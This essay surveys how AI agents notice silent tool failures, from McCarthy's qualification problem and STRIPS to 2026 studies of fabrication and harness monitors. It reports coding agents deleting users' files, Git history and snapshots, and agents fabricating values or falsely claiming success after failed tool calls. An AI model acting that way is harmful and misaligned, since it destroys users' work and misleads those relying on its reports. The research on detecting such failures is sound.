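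Even if the surrounding software parses a command perfectly, it can't tell from the command what the user wanted. If the agent puts the wrong path in `target`, every check in the pseudocode will pass and the spreadsheets will end up in the wrong folder. The agent could write the conditions itself, since it has the user's request, but then the same misunderstanding can affect both the command and the check. The Cursor agent that erased a drive had written its own check, which tested only whether the intended folder was gone.

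Developers also have to decide what the harness does when a check after the action fails. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes Outcome Monitors, which attach a note to the result. SilentGuard, from *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), withholds results that fail an exact check. Neither can act on a condition that nobody thought to include, and the qualification problem implies that some conditions will always be left out.

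## The view that no list of preconditions is ever complete

On this view, every list of preconditions leaves something out, so a longer list can't fully solve the problem. An agent should assume that a command will work unless it knows of a reason why not, check what the command did, and keep the means to reverse it. The computer scientist John McCarthy worked out the first of these ideas, assuming success by default, in the 1970s and 1980s.

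### The rowing boat

In a 1977 lecture, *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy tried to state common knowledge about boats in one sentence. If things enter a boat at one point on a shore, someone propels it to another point and the things get out, then they are at the second point. He called this "too rigid to be true", because a rowing boat may have a leak or no oars. Even if the rule excludes both problems, a critic can always demand another condition, such as McCarthy's own example that no passing hawk drops a cow turd onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat.

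Three years later McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, imagined giving someone an old puzzle about three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The solver proposes a bridge, because nobody ruled one out. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it. No rewording of the puzzle can rule out every such objection. Ordinary people can solve it as written because they assume that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it.

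McCarthy also rejected using probabilities instead. To work out the chance of a sea monster, people must first think of sea monsters, and they settle on the normal case before any such possibility occurs to them. This objection has less force for software agents, which run the same few commands millions of times. A developer can count how often copies are incomplete without knowing why. But the average rate may not predict well what happens with an unusual folder.

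### Three ways to write down `mkdir`

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describe STRIPS, a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. STRIPS needs three things for each action: a precondition, a list of facts the action makes false, and a list of facts it makes true. For creating a folder, they might be:

```
mkdir(name, parent)
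Precondition:  EXISTS(parent) and WRITABLE(parent) and FREE(name, parent)
Delete list:   FREE(name, parent)
Add list:      EXISTS(parent/name)
```

If the precondition follows from the program's model of the world, STRIPS can use the action in a plan. It then updates the model by removing the facts on the delete list and adding those on the add list. The folder therefore exists in the model after the action, even if the real disk is full. Precondition lists are easy to get wrong. In a worked example by Fikes and colleagues, the robot can go through a door if it is in the right room and the door connects the two rooms. The preconditions don't require the door to be open, although Fikes had included that condition for a similar action a year earlier.

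In the early 1990s the logician Raymond Reiter wrote preconditions as an axiom for when an action is possible. For `mkdir` with name *n*, parent folder *p* and situation *s*, it would be:

```
Poss(mkdir(n, p), s)  ≡  exists(p, s) ∧ writable(p, s) ∧ free(n, p, s)
```

The sign ≡ means "exactly when", so under the axiom the action requires all three conditions and nothing else can prevent it. A full disk makes the second part false. Reiter accepted this as a simplification, in which the programmer writes down the important conditions and ignores the minor ones.

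McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, found a form that stays true when the list is incomplete. Applied to `mkdir`, it looks like this:

```
¬ab(aspect1(n, p, s))  →  exists(p/n, result(mkdir(n, p), s))
¬writable(p, s)        →  ab(aspect1(n, p, s))
disk_full(p, s)        →  ab(aspect1(n, p, s))
```

Here `ab` stands for "abnormal". According to the top line, the folder exists after `mkdir` unless something about the attempt is abnormal in this one respect. The other lines give known exceptions. McCarthy's example was moving a block, which fails if something is on top of the block, something is already at the destination, or the block is too heavy. A programmer who later learns about disk quotas can add a line without changing the others. Until then the top line is still true, because a quota error counts as abnormal even though nobody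 has listed it.

McCarthy used a rule he named circumscription to get from these lines to a decision. The agent assumes that nothing is abnormal unless the facts it has considered imply that it is. If none of those facts implies a problem with `mkdir`, the agent concludes that the folder will exist.

### Why the rule doesn't tell an agent when to look

Suppose one agent has checked the disk and found plenty of room, and another has never checked. Neither knows of a fact that implies a full disk, so the rule gives both the same conclusion, even though only the first has evidence that there is room.

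McCarthy acknowledged in 1980 that the conclusion is correct only if the agent has taken all the relevant facts into account. He added that a program with a plan might carry it out at once or, more cautiously, look for further facts, but he gave no general rule for choosing. In the 1977 lecture he had called the question of when such a conjecture is plausible "completely unstudied". By 1984 he was recommending the method for "snap decisions", since it cannot weigh evidence.

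The rule lets an agent change its mind because in McCarthy's system, unlike in ordinary logic, a new fact can remove an old conclusion. If `mkdir` returns "Permission denied", the agent learns of an abnormality and stops believing the folder exists. A silent failure supplies no such fact, so the agent keeps its belief and moves on to `mv`.

McCarthy's 1984 paper also distinguishes assuming the normal case as a conjecture about the world, such as that a tool will work, from assuming it as a convention between people. If a customer orders a birdcage and the builder leaves off the top, the customer need not pay, even if he never mentioned that the bird could fly. A customer whose bird can't fly, such as a penguin, has to say so. By a similar convention, successful Unix commands print nothing, and an agent that takes silence as success goes wrong when a tool or harness doesn't follow that convention.

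### How a robot in 1971 checked its plans

STRIPS planned for Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera and a bar for pushing boxes. Its builders could not assume that a push had worked. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes a second program, PLANEX, which carried out each plan and checked its progress.

The later version of PLANEX stored a plan in a triangle table. The table below does this for a three-step job: create `archive`, copy the spreadsheets into it, and delete the originals. Each row lists the facts a step needs, and each column shows where they come from.

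| Needed for | True at the start | Result of step 1 | Result of step 2 | Result of step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: create `archive` | Parent folder is writable | | | |
| Step 2: copy | Originals exist | `archive` exists | | |
| Step 3: delete originals | Originals exist | | | |
| The goal | | | Copies are in `archive` | Originals are gone |

Before running a step, PLANEX checks everything that the rest of the plan depends on. For step 3, it checks the cells in the bottom two rows, up to and including the column for step 2. The originals must exist and the copies must be in `archive`. `rm` would run without the copies, but the goal requires them and no later step will make them. Fikes and colleagues call such a block of cells a kernel.

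PLANEX first checks whether the plan has reached its goal, then works backwards until it finds a kernel whose facts all hold. It runs the corresponding step and checks again. If the copy fails, the kernel for step 3 is false but the one for step 2 is still true, so PLANEX copies again and leaves the originals alone. If someone has already put copies in `archive`, it goes straight to step 3. If no kernel holds, it calls STRIPS to generate a new plan.

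Fikes illustrated this with a scenario he anticipated, not an actual run. The robot has to push three boxes together, but its model has one box in the wrong place, omits another and shows a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the unknown box, takes a picture, adds the box to its model and tries again. When it fails to find the misplaced box, it takes another picture and finds it already next to one of the others, so PLANEX skips a push. The closed door leads to a new plan with a longer route.

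In all three cases the robot detects the problem because the routine that moves it also updates the model. PLANEX tests its facts against that model rather than against the room itself, so if a routine wrongly recorded a push as successful, PLANEX would accept the record. The printed algorithm also sets no limit on retries. On a full disk it would repeat the copy forever, unless the table listed free space as a requirement and something reported that there was none.

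According to Fikes and colleagues, many of these difficulties would disappear if the robot made a new plan after every step, but in 1972 that required too much computation. Today's agents come close to this, because the model chooses each command after reading the last result. But they usually have no triangle table, so nothing outside the model tracks which earlier results the next command depends on.

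### Agents that tested their goals

James Firby's reactive action packages, which he presented in 1987, each contain a test for whether a task has succeeded and several methods of doing it. The system runs one method, applies the test, and tries another method if the test fails. It reports failure only when it has run out of methods. A package for creating a folder might test whether the parent folder lists `archive`, with `mkdir` as one method and a call to a file library as another. The test would detect that the folder was missing even if `mkdir` failed without a message.

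In the early 1990s, Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld at the University of Washington built software robots, or "softbots", that planned with Unix commands. Their planners represented both what a command would change and what the agent would learn from it. Running `ls`, for example, changes nothing but shows which files a folder contains.

Once a softbot had listed a whole folder, it could also conclude that any file missing from the list was not in the folder. This is McCarthy's jump to a conclusion, except that the agent must look in a folder before assuming it knows everything about it. The planners still assumed that whatever the agent observed was correct.

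Weld and Etzioni also worried about side effects. Their 1994 example was a softbot that is told to reduce disk use and deletes files that have no backup. They proposed letting users specify conditions that the agent must not disturb and others that it must restore before it finishes. Users would still have to think of those conditions in advance, which brings back the qualification problem.

### Making commands reversible

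An agent that can return everything to its earlier state doesn't need to know beforehand what might go wrong. There are several common ways to do this:

| Method | How to go back | When it doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Work on a copy | Discard the copy | The copy contains links to the original |
| Take a snapshot | Restore the saved state | The same command can delete the snapshot |
| Move to the trash | Move the files back | Something has emptied the trash |
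| Commit to Git first | Return to the earlier version | Some files were never committed, or the history is gone |

A snapshot preserves a view of a disk or folder as it was at one moment. Some filesystems can make one almost instantly because they copy nothing at first and keep the old data when a program writes new data. Moving files to the trash is also quick, but it frees no space, so it doesn't help an agent that deletes files because the disk is full.

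An agent can sensibly check less often when its commands are reversible. In the earlier example of an unchecked copy, eight hours of work were at stake and the expected loss was about 29 seconds. If a snapshot every ten minutes limits the damage to ten minutes of work, the expected loss falls to 0.6 seconds, which is less than the time it takes to list the backup. But somebody still has to notice the damage while the snapshot exists. If they notice late, restoring the snapshot may also discard good work done since.

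A snapshot also allows a broader check. The Cursor agent that erased a drive checked only whether the folder it meant to delete was gone. Comparing the drive with a snapshot would have shown everything else that had disappeared, without anyone having to predict what to look for. The agent would still need to judge which changes the user wanted.

### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a Windows project in 103 seconds. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé…* on the French site Developpez.com, the agent wrote a clean-up script that failed to recognize certain Windows links and destroyed the working folder and the local Git history. SC Media UK identifies the links as junctions, which are folders that point to other folders.

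A program that recognizes a junction can delete the pointer and leave its target alone. A program that takes it for an ordinary folder goes inside and deletes what it finds there. Suppose, for illustration, that a temporary folder contains this junction:

```
temp\data  ->  project\data
```

Before deleting the folder `temp`, an agent could reasonably check that the folder exists, that no program is using it and that the agent has permission to delete it. All three conditions could hold, and the deletion could still empty `project\data`. The list omits the condition that nothing inside `temp` points to live data, an omission that is obvious in hindsight.

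So the case supports the claim that lists are incomplete, but it offers less support for the proposed remedy. The script deleted about 470 files a second, far too fast for an agent that checks only between commands to intervene. The agent did eventually find out, and *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that it apologized. By then it had lost the obvious way to restore the files, because Git normally keeps a project's history in a hidden folder inside the project. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) also notes that the agent had deleted data that could have helped reverse the changes.

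Defenders of this view can reply that the agent only had a poor form of undo. A snapshot that the script had no permission to delete, or a copy of the repository on another computer, would have survived. In the `temp` example, moving the folder to the trash would have been better still. Within one drive, a move only changes where the folder is listed, so the junction moves with it and `project\data` stays intact. The agent would not need to know that junctions exist. Whatever later empties the trash would still have to handle them properly, but by then the user would have had time to notice a mistake.

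### When the way back is missing

In other cases, the damage depends largely on where the agent keeps the old version. In spikelab's *claude code ate my repo*, a user found that Git had stopped tracking 876 files and was tracking only 7. The user lost nothing permanently, because the files were still on disk and Git had recorded the mistaken removal as a new change, leaving the commit history intact.

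Git can't restore work it has never recorded. In *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, yurukusa counts three separate reports from April and May 2026 in which Claude Code destroyed uncommitted work with Git commands. Git's commands for returning to an earlier version can discard newer changes, so an agent should save the current state before it goes back.

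Snapshots are no safer if the agent can delete them. *Claude Code deletes developers’ production setup, including its database and snapshots* (NewMaxx, 2026) reposts a headline describing the loss of 2.5 years of records. Recovery software is a last resort, and on a solid-state drive it may be too late. The CyberSec Guru, a small security site, describes another deletion by Claude Code that ran for four minutes, although the agent noticed and tried to stop it. Recovery tools could still list the file names, but the drive had already erased the contents.

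Even setting up a safe place to work can go wrong. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model tried to redirect `$HOME`, the setting that holds the location of the user's home folder, to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. These cases were most common when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox, a restricted area that limits which files a program can reach. A sandbox's protection doesn't depend on the model setting `$HOME` correctly.

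### Observations can fail too

Looking at a folder is also an action, so it has preconditions that nobody can list in full. The agent needs permission to read the folder and a working shell, and it has to be looking in the right place. A second check to confirm the first would also have preconditions that nobody can list in full.

This regress is less serious than it sounds because a failed observation rarely damages anything. If one command in 200 fails silently and a check misses one failure in 50, one command in 10,000 fails unnoticed. This assumes the two errors are independent, which they are not when one fault disables the whole shell, as the `#` did in Cursor. Checking through a file library instead of the same shell reduces this risk.

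The agent also has to understand the output it sees. In the temporary spreadsheet folder case from *[Windows] Agent Shell*, the delete command printed an error for each file it couldn't remove and nothing for the files it did. The errors named folders at the root of the drive, far outside the target, which was enough to show that the command was deleting the wrong things. The agent treated the errors as a harmless failure to clean up.

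### Payments and messages

Restoring a snapshot cannot undo an email that someone has read. A second email can correct the first, but it won't make the recipient forget it. A business can refund a payment, but the refund is a new action with its own preconditions, and the customer may have paid an overdraft fee in the meantime.

Software can sometimes delay the moment when an action becomes irreversible. An email program can hold each message for a few minutes so that the agent can check it in the outbox and cancel it if necessary. After the delay, the agent can rely only on the conditions it checked beforehand, from a list that is bound to be incomplete. It can still limit the damage by starting small. An agent with 500 invoices to send can send one, confirm the amount and the recipient, and send the rest only if both are correct.

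## Whether agents notice failures, and whether stronger models notice more

The four views start to disagree over how well an agent can spot a failure without an error message. If agents usually notice a wrong result, and newer models notice more, training may solve much of the problem. If agents mainly react to error messages, the tool or the harness has to supply them. In the experiments so far, agents respond to most error messages but miss many wrong results that look plausible. Stronger models do better on some measures and hardly better on others.

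### A broken calculator

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave five language models arithmetic problems, each with a calculator's output. They altered the output by changing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign. For (2 + 3) × 5, the output might be 21, 205 or −25, with no error message.

When given a broken calculator, the models often copied its wrong number and invented a justification for it. Their accuracy fell as much as 47 percent below their best results without a calculator. A short warning in the prompt that the tool could be wrong, with a request to verify its output, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46 to 81 percent. GPT-4 had less room to improve and rose from 86 to 89 percent.

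Sun and colleagues then asked the models only to accept or reject each result, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. GPT-4 judged 92 percent of them correctly even without a warning. The larger models could reject most wrong results even for sums they could not solve, but the smaller ones, once warned, also rejected many correct results.

A second test used two programs that help control a simulated household robot by recognising objects and planning movements. Their ordinary mistakes, such as taking a tomato for an apple, were harder to catch than faults introduced on purpose. With the best prompts, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 60 and 69 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed mistakes and false alarms.

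These models are now several generations old. Judging one result when asked is also easier than noticing a bad one in the middle of a job.

### Error messages and wrong values

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested agents on 24 longer tasks in simulated settings such as a file system, a trading account and a travel booking service. In each faulty run, the software was set to break one tool call. It could make the call time out, remove the tool, reject an argument as if it had been renamed, or return a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent or a list missing an item. Only the wrong values came without an error message.

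Six models completed 1,920 runs, a fifth of which had no fault. Another model then read what the agent wrote after the affected call and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3 percent |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8 percent |
| A correct result | 26.8 percent |

Agents responded about equally often to timeouts, missing tools and renamed arguments, although each requires a different next step. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message more than to the content of a result.

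The bottom row shows how often agents report problems that don't exist. If they would have reported a problem in 26.8 percent of runs whatever the tool returned, then a wrong value prompted a report in about 44 percent of the remaining runs, compared with 88 percent for an error message.

Kraishan also compared the final state of each faulty run with that of a clean run by the same model. Two clean runs matched only 63.3 percent of the time, because the models make different choices from run to run. Runs in which the agent read a wrong value matched a clean run 60.4 percent of the time, which is not clearly lower. Only removing a tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9 percent. However, the wrong values changed only what the agent read, not the underlying data, so an agent could leave the data correct and still give the user a wrong number.

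It is also unclear how much noticing helps. After the same type of fault, agents that noticed it were more likely to reach the expected state, but some of this difference was due to differences between the models.

### Half a table and a locked database

Kaynar and colleagues graded final answers, so they could detect wrong numbers that comparing final states would miss. The operating system enforced real file permissions, but the software simulated some other faults, such as a locked database, by returning the real program's error message. Each retry on the locked database had a 50% chance of succeeding.

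Averaged over the four agents, these were the outcomes for four of the nine faults:

| Fault | Correct answer | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5 percent | 38.3 percent | 22.2 percent |
| Malformed output | 55.6 percent | 16.4 percent | 28.1 percent |
| Permission denied | 6.6 percent | 15.3 percent | 78.1 percent |
| Locked database | 55.3 percent | 6.1 percent | 38.6 percent |

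The agent that totalled half a sales table at 32,000 dollars had received partial data. The rate of 38.3 percent probably understates the danger of this fault, because in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, it left the output unchanged, for example when the result had only one row and could not be shortened. After a permission error, agents seldom found the right answer but usually admitted that they could not get the data.

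Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of a tool's reply affects fabrication by breaking the same tool call in 27 tasks and varying only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2 percent of runs after partial data, 19.8 percent after a valid but empty result, and 16.0 percent after a refusal. The DeepSeek-V4 agent fabricated in 25 percent of runs after partial data and in none after a refusal. By contrast, the smallest agent, Llama 3.1 8B, fabricated almost as often after a refusal (33 percent) as after partial data (37 percent), so a clear refusal does not prevent fabrication in every model.

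When a lasting fault returned a visible error, agents that retried more were less likely to make up an answer. They fabricated in 20.7 percent of runs with at most one retry and in 7.0 percent of runs with three or more. When the fault returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91 percent of the runs where the fault occurred. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", because the agent accepts the faulty data when it first receives it and builds on it.

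Repeating the call would not have revealed that half of the sales table was missing, because the fault was set to persist. An agent that counted the rows in the database would probably have noticed, because a count query returns a single row, which the fault could not shorten.

### Replies marked as successful

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked models for values that only an internal system could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The model had to call a tool, but the tool never returned a usable value. Some replies had the status "error", while others had the status "ok" but the value was missing, garbled, out of date or replaced by a placeholder.

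They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or withheld it for a made-up reason such as a privacy policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest answers to 14.1 percent of the 688 questions in the main analysis. After an "error" status the rate was zero. After an "ok" status it depended on what the reply contained:

| Reply with the status "ok" | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
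| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3 percent |
| Value garbled | 23.3 percent |
| Information out of date | 18.6 percent |
| No data | 8.1 percent |
| Reply cut off before the value | 3.5 percent |

The highest figure includes answers that only repeated the placeholder. This makes it less alarming, because a user who is told that the balance is "[REDACTED]" can see that something is wrong.

The low rate for replies that were cut off probably differs from the 38.3 percent that Kaynar and colleagues found for partial data because Sethi and colleagues cut the reply before the requested value, which left an obvious gap. When half of a sales table is missing, the remaining rows still add up to a total, so there is no obvious gap. Truncation is therefore harder to notice when the remaining data produces a wrong answer than when the answer is missing.

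The zero result for explicit errors does not hold in general either, as the permission errors in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment show. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested six models after tool failures and reported false claims of success in 22.8 percent of responses under its basic instructions.

### Giving up at a rate limit

When a service refuses a request because of a rate limit, it normally returns an explicit error, so the agent can easily notice the failure but still has to wait and retry. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The agents completed 93.75 percent of tasks when the injected faults were rate limits, compared with 98.75 percent when they were timeouts. According to Gupta, agents sometimes abandoned a task after hitting a rate limit instead of retrying.

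Each fault was tested in only 80 runs, and the difference was four runs (75 successes against 79), which is weak evidence that rate limits are especially hard. The explanation is still consistent with Xu and Wu's experiment, in which agents seldom recovered from a rate limit when the message contained only an instruction to wait.

Gupta also compared a simple agent with one that criticises its own failed attempts. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the self-critical one from 35 of 52. These tests used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which were already old when the paper appeared in January 2026.

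### Reminders to check

Kraishan tested the simplest remedy, asking the agent to be careful, by adding a line to Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt that told it to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. The model noticed 59.6 percent of wrong values with the line and 60.6 percent without it. The test covered only one instruction and one model, with and without its reasoning mode, so other wordings might do better.

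Kaynar and colleagues tested an honesty prompt that told agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value that no tool had returned. It lowered fabrication from 17.3 to 13.7 percent overall and from 15 to 6 percent after permission errors, but with partial data, fabrication went from 38 to 40 percent. The instruction doesn't help an agent that mistakes half a table for the whole one, because the agent doesn't recognize its answer as fabricated.

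Kraishan suggests that a short warning worked so well in the calculator test because the models of 2024 had only one output to judge, whereas an agent in the middle of a task also has a plan to carry out. The calculator models could also work out the right answer themselves. An agent that reads a customer's balance from a database usually has nothing to compare it with.

Sethi and colleagues had more success with a specific instruction. Before answering, the model had to write a line with either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, and the prompt listed what counted as a failure, including empty results and unreadable text. This cut the rate of dishonest answers from 14.10 to 0.87 percent. An instruction to verify the result, without the status line, cut it only to 6.54 percent. Sethi and colleagues argue that the line works because it gives the model an accepted alternative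 to answering. Most agents lack such an alternative, and the researchers found no instruction on what to do after a tool failure in the standard prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks.

But the benchmark contained only failed calls, so it cannot measure how often the status line would make a model reject a good result. Most of its failures also left something visibly missing or wrong. If a sales table were incomplete but looked complete, a model would presumably write `OK`.

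### A second model as monitor

Kaynar and colleagues also paired each agent with a monitor, which combined ordinary code with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once an error appeared, the monitor reviewed each later step and could send the agent advice, for example to stop repeating a call that would never succeed. It also checked the final answer. The code searched the tools' output for the answer's main values and, where possible, recalculated totals and averages from the rows the agent had retrieved. If the answer failed the check, the agent could revise it once.

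With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent and fabrications fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. Most of the final check uses code because an earlier version, which just asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, did badly. Of the earlier version's 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones.

The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. It never acted in 224 of the 324 such runs, because only errors trigger it and there were none. The final check could not help much either. If an agent adds up half a sales table and gets 32,000 dollars, code that adds up the same rows will get the same total. To find the mistake, the monitor would have to query the database itself, as the wrapper from Mansoor and colleagues does after an unclear reply.

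The monitor also uses a lot of compute, averaging 6.4 model calls per run to supervise an agent that took 11 steps. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it reduced fabrication by 6.9 percentage points but also reduced correct answers by 5.7 points.

### Does reasoning help an agent notice?

Many current models can write out reasoning before they reply, but findings differ on whether this helps them spot a strange result. Kaynar and colleagues found that it broadly does, as one would expect, while Kraishan found the opposite.

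| | Kraishan | Kaynar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they compared | Reasoning models and ordinary models from the same family | The same agents with and without written reasoning |
| What they measured | Whether the agent's message treated the result as a problem | Whether the final answer was wrong or unsupported |
| What they found | Reasoning models noticed 9.3 points less often | Fabrication rose by 8.3 points without written reasoning |

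In Kraishan's experiment, the drop in noticing was largest for Qwen (16.6 points), smaller for Claude (6.2), and too small to be reliable for DeepSeek (4.0). Reasoning models were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action after a fault, but they recovered about as often as ordinary models. When Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent overall and from 38 to 52 percent with partial data. The share of correct answers stayed the same, so the additional fabrications tended to replace honest failures.

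These results are compatible because the two comparisons differ. Kraishan's ordinary models were instructed to work step by step and could write down their thoughts between tool calls, so that comparison shows the effect of adding a separate reasoning phase to models that could already reason in writing. Kaynar and colleagues compared some written reasoning with none. Some reasoning may help a good deal while more of it adds little.

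The studies also measure different outcomes. Suppose an agent spots a wrong value while reasoning, gets the right one from another source and never mentions the problem. Kraishan would count this as a failure to notice, because that study judges agents by what they write in their messages. Kaynar and colleagues would count it as a correct answer. An agent can also mention a problem and still use the wrong value.

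In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) corrupted the output of a web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. They then recorded how often the agent's final answer contained the false content. When that content was plausible, the reasoning versions of two sizes of Qwen3 repeated it less often than the non-reasoning versions did, whichever tool it came from. For the larger size, for example, the rate for wrong calculations was 37.9 percent without reasoning and 19.2 percent with it. Reasoning therefore led to better final answers in the same model family where Kraishan found the largest drop in noticing, though the tasks were different.

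The Qwen3 reasoning models often noticed a wrong calculation and still passed it on. In 88 to 96 percent of the runs where they passed one on, they mentioned a conflict in their reasoning, and in 64 to 73 percent their reasoning contained the correct value. Across all 14 models, agents that passed on false search results or calculations warned the user in only 4.2 percent of their answers.

Yang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three open models just after a calculation returned its result. The classifiers separated right results from wrong ones almost perfectly. This suggests that the models' internal activity contained some sign of the error and that the models often did not act on it. It doesn't prove that the models recognised the error, because a classifier can use information that the model ignores.

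### Do stronger models notice more?

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, ran nine models on 400 multi-step tasks, first with working tools and then with faults. Some faults produced an error message. Others returned a reply in the right format with impossible or misleading content, such as a negative number of items in stock. These are the success rates for four of the models when the fault was temporary, so that repeating the call would have fixed it:

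| Model | No fault | Error message | Wrong value | Wrong value, with a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 percent | 49 percent | 6 percent | 28 percent |
| GLM-5.1 | 76 percent | 60 percent | 8 percent | 15 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 percent | 60 percent | 7 percent | 43 percent |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42 percent | 42 percent | 3 percent | 10 percent |

With working tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded nearly twice as often as Qwen3.5-397B, but both nearly always failed when tools returned wrong values and the models had no warning. A warning that tools can fail, with a description of how to recover, helped Claude and Gemini much more than it helped Qwen. These stronger models seem better able to deal with a wrong value once something prompts them to look for one. Even with the warning, the nine models' recovery rate was on average 37 percentage points lower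 for wrong values than for explicit errors.

Zhu and colleagues also compared six open models by size. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a success rate 17.9 percentage points higher on tasks without faults, but a rate of recovery from faults only 4.9 points higher. This trend is rough because the six models come from four developers and differ in training as well as size.

The advantage of stronger models is clearer in fixing problems than in noticing them. Kaynar and colleagues normally stopped agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted this restriction, the share of correct answers after a permission error rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent for DeepSeek-V4 and from zero to 4.2 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Changing the permission is a useful repair in a test folder, but on a real computer somebody may have set it on purpose.

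General ability did not predict fabrication well in that experiment. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% versus 67.6%) but fabricated more than three times as often (19.0% versus 5.5%). Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, found that stronger models relied on a tool more. They gave small Qwen2.5 models a classifier that predicted a research paper's subject from a citation network. The classifier worked, but it made many mistakes. Among models that could use it, the share of answers that matched the classifier's rose from 60 percent at 1.5 billion parameters to 98 percent at 7 billion.

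Relying on the classifier was mostly reasonable. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model was right only 16 to 42 percent of the time, depending on the part of the network, while the classifier was right 30 to 71 percent of the time. An agent that used the subjects of neighbouring papers did better than the classifier in one part of the network, but Wang and Vemuri gave that information only to that agent, so the agent that relied on the classifier could not have used it. The agent that relied on the classifier could have checked a second score that showed when the classifier was likely to be wrong, but in 83 percent of cases it made only one call and never checked that score.

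A model with 7 billion parameters is small by current standards, so the trend may not continue in larger models. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, larger models generally passed on less false content. When search results were false but plausible, GPT-5.4 nano passed on the false content 83 percent of the time, and the larger GPT-5.4 mini 72 percent. Both models solved more than 90 percent of the sums without a tool. But when the code tool gave a wrong result for a sum they could solve alone, nano passed it on in 60 percent of runs and mini in 49 percent.

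Whether agents notice a wrong result also seems to depend on how it reaches them. Six models passed along wrong calculations in 40 percent of runs when the code tool returned them, but in only 2 percent when the same output came in a message from the user. Yang and colleagues note that these conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool available. Still, tests that paste a false result into the prompt may make agents look more sceptical than they are.

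Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on a subset of the search questions. All four gave the plausible false answer about half the time. On questions they had answered correctly without a search, they switched to the false answer 33 to 40 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence of carelessness than the results with sums, because some questions were about facts that change. A model is often right to use a search result over its own memory of who leads a country.

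The newest models in the other studies are older or smaller. Kraishan tested Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and V3, and Qwen3, while Kaynar and colleagues tested Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4 and two Llama models. Zhu and colleagues included GPT-5.5, and the next section covers GPT-5.6 under silent faults. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, from the GPT-6 and Claude Fable families, so we don't know how often those models would accept half a sales table.

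## Whether a warning is enough or a failed result must be withheld

Agents miss many wrong results, so ordinary software can check for them instead. When it finds one, it can attach a warning and let the model decide what to do, or it can withhold the result so that the model has nothing to report. The monitor that Kaynar and colleagues built gives advice and lets the agent answer again. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested both options on the same tasks. With a plain warning, agents still gave most of the wrong answers. Withholding the results removed nearly all of the wrong answers, but agents also gave very few right ones while the service was faulty.

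### A count that has to add up

Their system, SilentGuard, mainly looks for ignored search conditions, the fault that SilentProbe found in commercial services. Suppose a catalog holds 150 tumor samples, of which 60 passed quality control, and an agent asks how many samples meet both conditions. The harness sends two more queries of its own:

| Query | Working service | Service that ignores the quality condition |
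|---|---|---|
| Tumor samples that passed | 60 | 150 |
| Tumor samples that did not pass | 90 | 150 |
| All tumor samples | 150 | 150 |

The first two counts must add up to the third. They do with the working service, but with the faulty one they add up to 300, so at least one of the counts must be wrong. In symbols, *N*(*R* and *C*) + *N*(*R* and not *C*) = *N*(*R*), where *C* is the condition under test, *R* is the rest of the query and *N* is the number of matches.

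The harness tests each condition in turn, so a query with three conditions needs six extra queries. If the test fails, the harness sends the agent's query once more. If the test fails again, the harness removes the count from the reply and tells the agent not to guess. If the agent still answers with an unchecked count, the harness rejects the answer twice and then reports that the count cannot be determined.

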